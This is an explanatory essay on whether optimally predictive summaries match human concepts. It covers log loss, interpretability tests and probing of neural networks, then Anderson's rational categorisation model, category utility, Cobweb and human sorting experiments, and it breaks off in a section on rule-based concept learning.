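# Does optimal prediction yield interpretable concepts in learned AI representations?

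## What does it mean for a predictive system to have interpretable concepts?

A predictive system uses what it has observed to assign probabilities to what it has not. Weather models do this, as do language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word of a text. People also do it, for example when they see that an animal has feathers and expect it to lay eggs. All of them rely on some summary of what they have observed, since much of the detail is irrelevant to the prediction. Psychologists came to study such summaries by asking why people sort things into the categories they do, and machine-learning researchers by trying to work out what trained networks had learned. Both groups face the question of whether the summaries that predict best are also ones that people can understand.

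### Representations, latent variables and categories

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, or neurons, and each unit computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers its units compute, which the network then uses to make its prediction. With 256 units, the representation is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A feature is a single unit, or a direction in that space, that responds to some pattern in the input. The definition includes directions because a pattern may show up clearly in a weighted sum of many units but not in any single unit.

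A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain the observations. For example, a doctor who suspects measles after seeing a fever, a cough and a rash is using a latent variable, the disease, to explain why the symptoms occur together. Categories can also serve as latent variables. A category is a group of objects that a predictor treats alike when it predicts their attributes, which are observable properties such as having wings. (Psychologists often call attributes "features" too, but these are different from the features of a network.) Unlike a latent variable, a representation is something the system actually computes. Researchers have to find out whether a given representation contains an estimate of a given latent variable.

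How the system learned also matters. In supervised learning, people label every example with the right answer, such as "mud turtle" for a photograph, and the network learns to predict the label. Unsupervised learning uses no such labels. In self-supervised learning, which is one form of it, the training procedure hides part of the data, such as the next word of a text or a patch of an image, and the network learns to predict the hidden part. It is not very surprising to find the category "mud turtle" inside a network trained on turtle labels, but finding it inside a self-supervised network is more interesting, although human writing already contains many human categories that a network trained on it could pick up.

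### Scoring a prediction

To ask which summaries predict best, one needs a score. The usual one is log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

- probability 0.9 for what happened: −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits
- probability 0.5 for what happened: −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

Lower loss is better, and a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose an event occurs nine times in ten. A forecaster who always gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits, while one who always gives it 0.5 averages 1 bit. Always giving it 0.99 is worse than 0.9, with an average of 0.68 bits, because the loss is so large when the event doesn't occur. Over many cases, the forecaster whose probabilities match the true ones has the lowest average loss.

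We can define four more terms using the same score. The entropy of a variable is the lowest expected log loss achievable in predicting it without further information (0.47 bits for the event above). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra expected loss from forecasting with one probability distribution when another is the true one (0.53 bits for the forecaster who always gives 0.5). The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one of them reduces, on average, the lowest achievable loss in predicting the other. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps predict the other.

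In a small example, half the animals in a collection are birds; 90% of the birds fly, and 10% of the other animals do. Without knowing an animal's category, one can do no better than give flight a probability of 0.5, for an average log loss of 1 bit. Knowing the category reduces the average loss to 0.47 bits, so category and flight share 0.53 bits of mutual information. If flying and singing are conditionally independent given the category, then hearing a known bird sing does not help predict whether it flies, and the category is all one needs to remember to relate the two attributes.

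Optimal prediction means achieving the lowest expected log loss possible with the available information. An optimal prediction can still be uncertain, and the optimum depends on what the observer has to work with. Someone identifying a bird from its silhouette alone has a different optimum from someone who also hears its song. The definition covers only the probabilities a system outputs and does not specify what form its internal summary should take.

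### Interpretable to whom, and by what test?

Log loss can be defined without reference to a person, but it is hard to see how interpretability could be. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of a medical diagnosis explained using the notion "intraepithelial", which may be just what a doctor needs but gibberish to the patient. They therefore count a representation as interpretable to a specific person if it lets the machine communicate with that person. They also argue that checking a system's concepts against labels from a database is not enough, because a learned concept can match its labels well and still carry information about an unrelated concept, and an expert may attach a different meaning to a label than the annotators did.

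Researchers have to measure interpretability by what people can do. According to Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, the most common approach is to test simulability, which is whether people can predict a model's behaviour in new circumstances. They devised a more hands-on test for generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an output such as an image. Participants adjusted the numbers one at a time, watching the image change, until it was close enough to a target. People should do this faster and more reliably if they understand what each number controls.

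In most tests of single features, participants name the feature, predict where it will respond, or pick out the item that does not belong. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used the first two in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They showed participants images to which a feature of a vision model responds strongly. Some participants then described the feature in their own words, and others clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected it to respond. Asking people whether they understand a feature cannot replace such tests, because the model whose features drew the most confident descriptions, of the six studied, was also the one whose features people were worst at locating.

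*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applies the odd-one-out test, which goes back to a 2009 study of word lists by Chang and colleagues, to features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each trial presented five snippets of text, four of which activated the feature, and the task was to find the one that did not. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, against 20% by chance. They conclude that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a phrase, as long as people can tell the cases where it applies from those where it does not. That seems right, but the test is lenient, because someone with only a rough idea of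 the feature may still spot a snippet on a quite different topic.

A feature or category is interpretable if people can say what it stands for or predict when it applies, as measured by a specified test. A result on one test may not hold for another test or for other people.

### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of whether prediction leads to human concepts tend to run together three claims:

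1. The categories that predict best are the categories that people have.
2. Human concepts are recoverable from a system trained to predict, in the sense that a simple fitted readout can extract them from its representation.
3. The system's own units are those concepts, so that one unit stands for one concept.

The claim about the best categories concerns the world and people's minds, so it could be true even if neural networks had never existed. It could also be false even if every human concept could be recovered from language models, because representing human categories helps a network predict human writing, whether or not those categories are the best ones for predicting anything else.

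A concept is recoverable if a readout can extract it from the system's activations. The standard readout is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations that a researcher fits to predict whether a concept is present. Its accuracy can depend heavily on which concept the researcher chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Nanda and colleagues, who studied a network trained only on move records from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to "me" or "you" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows which colour is to move can translate between the two descriptions, so the network had the information that the black-or white probes failed to extract reliably. A failed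 probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept.

A successful probe has limits too. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe on a language model can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and measure how well the probe predicts them. Even if the probe hasn't memorised the labels, the model may not rely on the concept when it predicts. To test that, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

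Whether single units stand for concepts is a separate question from whether concepts can be recovered from the representation. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Network Dissection*, using AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens. For each of the 256 units in one layer, they marked the image regions where the unit was most active and compared these with regions that people had labelled with about 1,200 visual concepts, from colours to objects. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough. They then applied a random rotation Q to the 256-dimensional list of activations f(x), giving Qf(x), so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller losses.

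Yet the rotated layer is exactly as good for prediction as the original, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation and produce the same outputs. Linear probes also work equally well, since if the weights w recover a concept from f(x), the weights Qw recover the same values from Qf(x). The rotation therefore preserved every linearly recoverable concept while removing most of the interpretable units. Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed set of labels, which is only a proxy for human understanding, but they checked it against human judgments. For units that people could interpret in this layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

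Networks can represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Single neurons then respond to unrelated things, so the lack of a neuron matching a concept is poor evidence that the network lacks that concept. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features, but neurons can still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. This account was roughly as compact as one using sparse autoencoder features. A compact account isn't necessarily interpretable, but in another task they found small sets of neurons with a describable job, such as getting from a city to the state it lies in.

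A layer full of interpretable units is also weak evidence about which categories predict best. The network may have units for certain categories because its labels or training text contained those categories, or because of how its designers built it.

### Why expect a yes, and why a no

Optimal prediction may yield interpretable concepts because human concepts may also serve prediction. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) builds on John Anderson's 1991 model, in which people learn the categories that best predict the attributes of objects. It proposes that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with those attributes. If something like this is right, human minds and trained networks are both under pressure to make good predictions and might well arrive at similar categories. But MacLellan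 and colleagues note that such an analysis has to assume an objective, a structure for the environment and limits on the learner, and a network may differ from a person in all three.

However, a useful concept need not be a human one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allows for concepts that have no natural human description. A more basic problem is that many different summaries can predict equally well. Any recoding that a later step can reverse, such as a rotation, keeps all the information in a representation and so leaves the lowest attainable log loss unchanged. If a network's individual units do line up with human concepts, something other than the loss must explain why the network uses those axes rather than others that would allow equally good predictions.

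One candidate is the activation function, a simple nonlinear operation that most networks apply to each unit separately, so that it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a version of the rotation experiment on image networks with and without this operation at the layer tested. In the ordinary network, rotation lowered the number of units that matched a concept, as Bau and colleagues had found. Without the activation function, rotation did not lower that number, but far fewer units matched a concept even before rotation.

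## What categories would an ideal predictor form?

The psychologist John Anderson tried to derive human categories from their function. In his rational model of categorisation, published in 1990 and developed further in 1991, a learner sees objects one at a time and must guess attributes it cannot observe, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Categories exist only to improve those guesses. A category's name is another attribute in this model, so predicting that people will call an animal a "bird" is the same kind of problem as predicting that it flies.

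### Anderson's rational model

The learner rarely knows for certain which category a new object belongs to. It therefore takes the prediction that each category would make and weights it by the probability that the object belongs there:

P(attribute | observed attributes) = Σₖ P(category k | observed attributes) × P(attribute | category k)

The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* describes a sports car that could be either a Ferrari, which would probably be red, or a British Lotus, which would traditionally be green. Someone who thinks a Ferrari is more likely should mostly expect red but still give green some probability.

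To get the weights, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each category by the probability of the observed attributes in that category, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The prior depends on how many objects the category already has. If the learner has seen n objects and put nₖ of them in category k, the prior probabilities for the next object are:

- existing category k: c·nₖ / ((1 − c) + c·n)
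- a new category: (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c·n)

Anderson called c the coupling probability. It is the probability, before the learner has seen any attributes, that two objects belong to the same category. With c near 1, nearly everything goes into one category, and with c near 0, nearly every object gets its own.

Within a category, the learner estimates how common an attribute is by counting the members that have it, after adding one imaginary member for each value the attribute can take. If all three animals in a category have wings, the estimate for wings is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 rather than 1. This smoothing keeps the learner from becoming certain after seeing only three animals. It also gives an estimate of 1/2 for a category with no members yet.

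Suppose a learner has seen four animals. Three have wings and lay eggs, and they form one category. The fourth has no wings, doesn't lay eggs, and is in its own category. The learner then sees a fifth animal with wings and has to predict, using c = 0.5, whether it lays eggs.

| | Winged egg-layers | The fourth animal | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Probability of wings in the category | 4/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
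| Prior × probability of wings | 0.480 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| Probability of the category, given wings | 0.742 | 0.103 | 0.155 |
| Probability of eggs in the category | 4/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the products gives 0.742 × 0.8 + 0.103 × 0.333 + 0.155 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. A learner who assumed the new animal was one of the winged egg-layers would predict 0.80. The first figure is lower because it includes the roughly one-in-four chance that the animal is something else.

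The learner also has to build the categories. When an object arrives, Anderson's procedure puts it in whichever category is most probable given its attributes and never moves it again. The fourth animal in the example got its own category this way. For joining the other three, the prior was 3/4 and the probability of having neither wings nor eggs was (1/5)², giving a product of 0.03. For a new category, the figures were 1/4 and (1/2)², giving the higher product of 0.0625. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, trace the procedure to Anderson's beliefs that people need to be able to make predictions at any time, not only after long deliberation, and that they tend to see an object as coming from one particular category.

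### Averaging over every partition

Anderson's prior turned out to be one that statisticians already used. As Sanborn and colleagues explain, Radford Neal pointed out in 1998 that the model is equivalent to a Dirichlet process mixture. A mixture model treats data as coming from several hidden groups, each with its own distribution of attributes, and the Dirichlet process version leaves the number of groups open. It assigns a prior probability to every partition, meaning every way of dividing the objects so that each belongs to exactly one category. For N objects in K categories of sizes n₁ to n_K, with α = (1 − c)/c, the probability is

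P(partition) = α^K × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)]

The formula depends only on the sizes of the categories, so the order in which the objects arrived makes no difference. It also includes an assumption about how often new kinds appear. With c = 0.5, the expected number of categories is about 5 for 100 objects and between 7 and 8 for 1,000, so new kinds keep turning up but more and more rarely. That may be reasonable for animals or furniture, but an equally rational learner with a different assumption would form different categories.

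The learner does not know which partition of the objects is right, so the exact Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability given the data. The number of partitions grows from 15 for four objects to 115,975 for ten, which is why Anderson needed an approximation.

Four animals can be partitioned in only 15 ways, so the full calculation is manageable. The two-category scheme in the example is the most probable partition, at 33%. Putting all four animals in one category is next, at 16%, and the other 13 partitions share the rest. Averaging over all 15 lowers the probability that the winged newcomer lays eggs from 0.71 to about 0.65. If the model's assumptions are right, 0.65 is the prediction with the lowest expected log loss, and predicting 0.71 instead increases the expected loss by about 0.01 bits. The difference is tiny here, but it shows that a single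 scheme of categories only approximates ideal prediction.

An exact Bayesian predictor doesn't have a list of categories that one could read off. The closest thing it has is the probability that two objects belong to the same category, which in the example is 62% for any two of the winged animals and 28% for a winged animal and the fourth animal. People can understand such numbers, at least for four animals, but they don't divide the animals into "birds" and "other animals".

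### Why order matters

A learner that commits to one partition can end up with different categories depending on the order in which it meets the same objects. Take four animals and three attributes: a robin has wings, lays eggs and sings; a duck has wings and lays eggs; a bat only has wings; and a dog has none of the three. With c = 0.5 and the same smoothing as before, Anderson's procedure gives:

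- robin, dog, duck, bat: {robin, duck, bat} and {dog}
- robin, dog, bat, duck: {robin} and {dog, bat, duck}
- robin, duck, bat, dog: all four together

Swapping the last two animals moves the duck from the robin's category to the dog's. When the bat arrives before the duck, it joins the dog, since neither of them lays eggs or sings. The duck matches the robin better than it matches the dog and the bat, but it joins them because their category now has two members and therefore twice the prior probability of the robin's. The procedure cannot go back and put the duck with the robin.

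Anderson and Michael Matessa tested this kind of effect with 16 objects, presented so that the early ones emphasised either the first two or the last two attributes. Anderson's procedure always divided the objects along one of the attributes emphasised early on, as did 25 of 40 human participants. Sanborn and colleagues compared Anderson's procedure with a particle filter, which chooses each new assignment at random in proportion to its probability and can track several partitions at once. The division followed the early emphasis in 63% of runs with a single partition but in only 52% with 100 partitions, where the effect of order had almost disappeared. The order effects therefore come from the shortcut and not from the goal of predicting well.

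Committing to the most probable option can also be nearly arbitrary. On a different learning task, Sanborn and colleagues found cases in which the second most probable option was up to 0.9997 times as probable as the first. The results then depended on how precisely the computer stored its numbers. A person might well find the resulting categories easy to describe, even though an almost equally probable set could have been chosen instead.

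### Category utility and the basic level

Anderson's model does not directly measure how useful any one category is. Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed such a measure in 1985, which they called category utility: how much better someone can guess an object's attributes after learning that it belongs to the category. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, derive it from a simple guessing game. They assume that people guess an attribute as often as it occurs, so that for an attribute with probability p they guess it with probability p, and the chance that they guess it and are right is p². Learning the category changes this from P(f)² to P(f | c)². Adding up over the attributes, and multiplying by how often the category comes up, gives

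CU(c) = P(c) × Σⱼ [P(fⱼ | c)² − P(fⱼ)²]

In their example, a third of newspapers are tabloids. All newspapers use black ink, so knowing that a paper is a tabloid does not help predict its ink color. But 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of newspapers overall. The category utility of "tabloid" on these two attributes is therefore 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) ≈ 0.15.

Someone who expects a cover picture with probability 0.9 would be right more often by guessing "picture" every time than by guessing this way. Corter and Gluck chose the rule because experiments had found that people tend to guess like this, but the same formula can be derived without it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each value of an attribute and is scored by squared error instead of log loss. The lowest expected penalty is then 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and category utility,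 taken over all the values, is the reduction in that penalty. Replacing the squares with the corresponding logarithmic terms gives the reduction in log loss. Corter and Gluck report that the two versions rank categories almost identically, and MacLellan and colleagues use the logarithmic version in their mutual-information account.

Corter and Gluck wanted to explain why people prefer some levels of description to others. Shown a picture of a chair, most people call it a "chair", even though "furniture" and "kitchen chair" would also be correct. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues had studied this preference in the 1970s and called the preferred level the basic level. One early proposal was that basic categories have the highest P(category | attribute), the probability that an object with a given attribute belongs to the category. This measure always favours the most general category, because anything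 with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Using P(attribute | category) instead generally favours the most specific category, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Category utility can favour a level in between, because general categories cover more objects but are less informative about each one.

To test the measure, Corter and Gluck used lists of attributes that people had given for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. Basic categories such as apple and chair had average scores between 1.13 and 1.54, while more specific ones such as Macintosh apple had average scores between 0.69 and 0.84. All nine basic categories scored higher than the broader categories above them and the narrower ones below them.

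This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test design guaranteed that the general categories would score zero. In the fruit test, for example, every object was a fruit, so knowing that an object was a fruit did not help predict its attributes. When Corter and Gluck added an invented category to contrast with each general one, sharing none of its attributes, only five of the nine basic categories still scored highest, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". "Apple" and "peach" scored higher than "fruit" again once "fruit" and its contrasting category shared two attributes. The most useful category therefore depends on which other objects a person expects to encounter. For example, "fruit" could be the most useful category for someone who is foraging, but it is no use to someone who works in a fruit shop.

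The lists also came from people who already had the categories. They chose which attributes to mention and listed them under names like "apple", so the test could only compare levels of an existing hierarchy. It could not show that a predictor starting from raw observations would form the category "apple". Experiments with invented objects avoid part of this problem. In four such hierarchies, category utility was highest at the level that people handled best, although in one of them another level tied for highest.

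### Learning a hierarchy with Cobweb

Category utility scores categories but does not provide a way to find them. *Knowledge Acquisition via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) introduced Cobweb, an algorithm that uses category utility to organise data for the best possible inference. Cobweb builds a tree whose top node covers all the objects. The nodes below it divide the objects into categories, and each of these may divide further. Every node stores the share of objects it covers and how often each attribute occurs among them.

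To compare different ways of dividing the objects, Cobweb takes the average category utility of the categories in the partition:

score = (1/K) × Σₖ CU(category k)

The division by K, the number of categories, is essential because without it, giving every animal its own category can score as well as grouping similar animals. In the earlier example of three winged egg-layers and one animal with neither attribute, the two-category scheme and the scheme with one category per animal both make the attributes perfectly predictable. Both have a total category utility of 0.75, counting the presence and absence of an attribute as two values. Dividing by K gives 0.375 for two categories and about 0.19 for four. A single category for all the animals scores zero.

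If the probabilities are known, splitting a category can never make its members' attributes harder to predict, so something other than predictive accuracy has to stop the splitting. Cobweb limits it by averaging its score over the number of categories. In Anderson's model, the prior limits it, and so does the difficulty of estimating a category's attributes from only two examples. An ideal predictor that already knew all the probabilities would predict no better with the category "bird" than with a separate category for every individual bird.

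When a new object arrives, Cobweb starts at the top of the tree and considers four options at each level:

- put the object in one of the existing categories;
- create a new category for it;
- merge the two categories that suit it best and put it in the result;
- split the best-matching category and move its subcategories up a level.

It takes the option with the highest score and repeats the process one level down. Merging and splitting let it undo some earlier choices, which Anderson's procedure cannot do, though the order of the objects still affects the result somewhat.

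*The Structure and Formation of Natural Categories* (Fisher and Langley, 1990) shows a tree that Cobweb built from the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives. At the top level, the best partition for prediction had three categories, which were 98% Democratic, 88% Democratic and 81% Republican. The two mostly Democratic groups voted differently on some issues. For example, 65% of one group voted for free exports, compared with 17% of the other. Anyone who follows American politics could make sense of these categories, but party names alone wouldn't describe them.

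Fisher and Langley also hid attributes of new records and had Cobweb predict them. It predicted a member's party correctly about 90% of the time, in a House that was 60% Democratic. On an immigration bill that had split the members almost evenly, it was right only 55% of the time, because that vote was only weakly related to their other votes. For some attributes of this kind, Cobweb could even do worse than chance, because it sorted each record down to the most similar one in the tree and copied that record's accidental attributes along with the informative ones. Stopping at a more general category improved the predictions. The most useful category for an object can therefore depend on which attribute is being predicted.

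### Independent attributes and disjoint categories

Both Anderson's model and the version of Cobweb that MacLellan and colleagues use assume that attributes are conditionally independent within a category. Fisher and Langley describe a category as an auxiliary variable that can make attributes independent in this way. The assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities a model has to store. A full table for 20 yes-or-no attributes needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities, while five categories with independent attributes need only 104 (four for the category sizes and 20 for each category's attributes).

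The independence assumption also determines which categories the learner forms. Suppose that small birds usually sing and large ones don't. Size and song are then not independent within the category "bird", so a learner with enough data will predict better by dividing it into small singers and large non-singers. With enough categories, it can represent any pattern of correlations, if necessary by using a separate category for every combination of attributes. The assumption therefore doesn't limit how well the learner can eventually predict. But a different learner could keep "bird" as one category, record that small birds tend to sing, and predict just as well. If the categories in Anderson's model look natural to people, that is partly because he chose this form for them.

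The assumption of disjoint categories seems harder to defend. A single partition puts each animal in one category, but people put animals into several at once. They group whales with cows and bats as mammals, and with sharks and squid as sea creatures. Knowing that a whale is a mammal helps predict that it suckles its young, and knowing that it lives in the sea helps predict that it has a streamlined body. A single partition can capture both groupings only by having a category for each combination, which takes 12 categories for four anatomical groups and three habitats. If ten attributes depend on anatomy and ten on habitat, the learner has to estimate 12 × 20 = 240 probabilities, many of them from only a few animals. With two separate partitions, it would have to estimate 4 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 70.

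CrossCat, a model that Patrick Shafto and colleagues developed, can categorise the same objects in more than one way. It divides the attributes into groups and partitions the objects separately for each group. Both steps use a Dirichlet process prior, so the model infers from the data how many partitions there are and how many categories each contains. Applied to animals and their attributes, it found one partition that was largely taxonomic and another that was largely ecological. People can easily recognise both, whereas combining them into a single partition would have produced narrow categories such as "mammals that live in the sea".

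CrossCat still assigns each attribute to a single partition. Thick blubber is typical of mammals that live in cold water, but neither being a mammal nor living in cold water is enough to predict it. To predict blubber well, CrossCat would have to make one of its partitions finer, which would bring back some of the narrow categories that having two partitions had avoided.

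## Do people form the categories that predict best?

Anderson and his successors worked out which categories a good predictor would form. To test whether people form the same ones, psychologists have mostly used invented objects, because participants already have categories for real birds and chairs. The answer depends a good deal on whether the experimenter supplies the categories or people form their own.

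### Learning categories from feedback

The best evidence that people form the categories that predict best comes from tasks in which they learn categories by guessing and being corrected. MacLellan and colleagues tested their mutual-information account by simulating three such experiments with a version of Cobweb. Their program treats the category label as one more attribute to predict. It combines the predictions of up to 100 categories in its tree, giving more weight to those that fit the object best.

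In the first experiment, published by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth in 1977, 108 participants read 132 descriptions of fictional people and learned to sort them into Club 1, Club 2 or neither. Membership depended on age, education and marital status. Each club had a prototype, its most typical member, who did not appear among the training examples. Participants nevertheless classified the prototypes most accurately, and did worse the more a person differed from the prototype. Seeing similar examples ten times instead of once made participants more likely to recognise them, but not better at classifying them.

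The simulation reproduced most of this. The main difference was that the Club 2 prototype was less recognisable in the simulation than it was to participants. This may be because half the participants had read descriptions of the prototypes beforehand, and the published scores combine both halves.

The second set of data came from an experiment by Medin and Schaffer (1978), in which 32 participants learned to sort six geometric figures into two categories and then classified those six and six new ones. The figures varied in form, size, colour and position. MacLellan and colleagues compared how people and the program ranked the 12 figures, from most to least likely to be in category A. The rank correlation with people's order, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.95 for their program and 0.91 for Anderson's model. With only 12 figures, a few changing places would account for the difference.

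In another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, each figure can be written as four binary digits, and the most typical figure in category A was 1111. People classified 1010 more accurately than 1110, even though 1110 is closer to this prototype. The figure 1010 differs by one digit from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 differs by one digit from one other member of A and two members of B. People were evidently sensitive to particular examples as well as to the typical case, and so was the program.

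In the third experiment, by Smith and Minda (1998), 16 participants sorted 14 nonsense words over 560 trials. Each category contained one exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Participants got the exceptions wrong at first, began to improve about a third of the way through, and were getting them right on average from about halfway. The program showed a similar pattern when MacLellan and colleagues set its smoothing parameter, the number of imaginary examples for each value, to 2. With settings below 0.6 it classified the exceptions correctly from the first stage, and with some other settings it learned them only after the last stage. They chose 2 because it produced the human pattern, and they had used 1 and 0.1 for the other experiments.

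These simulations show that a learner with this objective can behave like people if someone tunes it. They don't show that the objective is responsible for the similarity, since the program also differs from Anderson's model in building a hierarchy, and MacLellan and colleagues have yet to test the two changes separately. A more basic limitation is that the experimenters chose the categories in advance, and participants might have formed quite different ones on their own.

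### Sorting without feedback

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, let people choose their own categories. Many everyday categories have what psychologists call a family resemblance structure, which means that the members tend to share attributes but no single attribute has to belong to all of them. Medin and colleagues expected people to create categories of this kind. They gave participants drawings of ten cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length, and asked them to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural or sensible.

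Two of the animals were prototypes that differed in all four attributes. Each of the others differed from one prototype in a single attribute. Writing each animal as four digits again, the two obvious ways to sort them are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By family resemblance | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 |
| By the first attribute | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 1000 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111 |

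Every participant sorted by a single attribute, for example putting the four-legged animals in one group and the eight-legged ones in the other.

If animals are grouped by a single attribute, knowing an animal's group does little to help someone predict its other attributes. When someone predicts all four attributes one at a time, knowing the group reduces the total log loss by 1.09 bits, compared with 1.11 bits for the family resemblance groups. But 1 bit of the 1.09 comes from the attribute that defines the groups, which a person must already know to put the animal in one, so the saving on the other three attributes together is only 0.09 bits.

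A version with 14 animals and six attributes is a clearer test. Grouping by family resemblance saves 2.45 bits and grouping by a single attribute saves 1.68, yet 19 of 20 participants still sorted by one attribute.

Medin and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from sorting by a single attribute. When they told 16 participants to use all the attributes, all 16 still used one. They told another 50 that the animals came from two genetically related groups and asked them to think about how each attribute might be an adaptation, and 49 used one. They then gave each attribute three values, so that no single attribute would divide the animals evenly. Eight of 41 participants produced the family resemblance groups, but only one of the eight described a strategy that fit family resemblance. Most of the other seven had used a rule such as grouping the four-legged animals with the eight-legged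 ones that had square heads. Some participants looked for tiny differences in tail length so that they could keep using one attribute.

People in these experiments preferred categories that are easy to state over ones that predict more. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) builds this preference into a model in which people first look for a defining attribute. But nobody asked the participants to predict anything, so they had no particular reason to choose the more predictive groups.

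The preference for sorting by a single attribute also weakened when the attributes were related. In later experiments, Medin and colleagues found that people would sort by correlated attributes instead, especially if they could see how one might cause the other. Family resemblance groups became fairly common when participants had background knowledge that linked the attributes. Models like Anderson's have trouble explaining this because they consider how often attributes occur together but not why.

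### Predicting from an uncertain category

Unlike the learner in Anderson's model, even people with suitable categories may not weigh all the possible ones when they make a prediction. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported in 1994 that people generally don't, after finding that changing the attributes of the less likely category made no difference to their predictions. Finding no difference is weak evidence, so in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* Murphy and Ross introduced a method that shows whether each answer fits the use of one category or several.

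Murphy, Chen and Ross describe the task in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*. Participants look at coloured shapes that several children have supposedly drawn. After learning that someone has found a new square, they say which child probably drew it and how likely that is, and then predict its colour. In one example, Federico has drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. The most common colour among Federico's squares differs from the most common colour among all the squares, so the prediction depends on whether a participant takes Cyrus into account.

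Participants gave the answer that takes both children into account only 30% of the time, even though they thought there was only about a 65% chance that Federico drew the square. When they had to write down a probability for every child before predicting the colour, they gave that answer 87% of the time. Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48 people and found a smaller but still large difference, 34% without writing down the probabilities and 69% with. Across their experiments, about a quarter of participants consistently used several categories.

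It seems that people can combine categories when they have more than one in mind, but they usually think of only one. How much this worsens their predictions varies. In the earlier example of the winged newcomer, considering only the most likely category would raise the predicted probability of egg-laying from 0.71 to 0.80, which adds less than 0.04 bits to the expected log loss. In the example of the square, it leads to predicting the wrong colour.

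Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, defend Anderson's model. They point out that it assumes attributes are independent within each category, which was not true in previous experiments. If shape and colour are correlated within a child's drawings, the model's formula no longer gives the best prediction, so people who depart from it aren't necessarily making a mistake.

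The Psychonomic Society describes a task by Konovalova and Le Mens that does meet the condition. Participants learned about mice and rats with different levels of two made-up hormones. Within each species, the two levels were unrelated. Participants then saw an animal's level of one hormone, without being told the species, and guessed its level of the other. When the animal could have been either species, they guessed about 55 or 75, the typical levels for the two species, rather than a number in between. The share of guesses near each level roughly matched the probability of that species. Across four experiments, Anderson's model fitted the responses better than two alternatives.

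This is only a partial defence. Together, the responses have the distribution the model predicts, but each answer is also what we would expect from someone who settles on one species, choosing the likelier one more often, and ignores the other. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking people for probabilities instead of a single number.

### Rules, simplicity and compression

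The sorting experiments suggest that people value simplicity as well as prediction, and simplicity is central to several theories. Noah Goodman and colleagues proposed in 2008 that people learn concepts as logical rules. Their model gives shorter rules a higher prior probability, adjusts the probabilities by how well each rule fits the examples, and allows for a few exceptions. It then predicts by averaging over the rules. This is still a Bayesian predictor, but it favors categories with short definitions, such as "has four legs", whereas Anderson's favors clusters of attributes.

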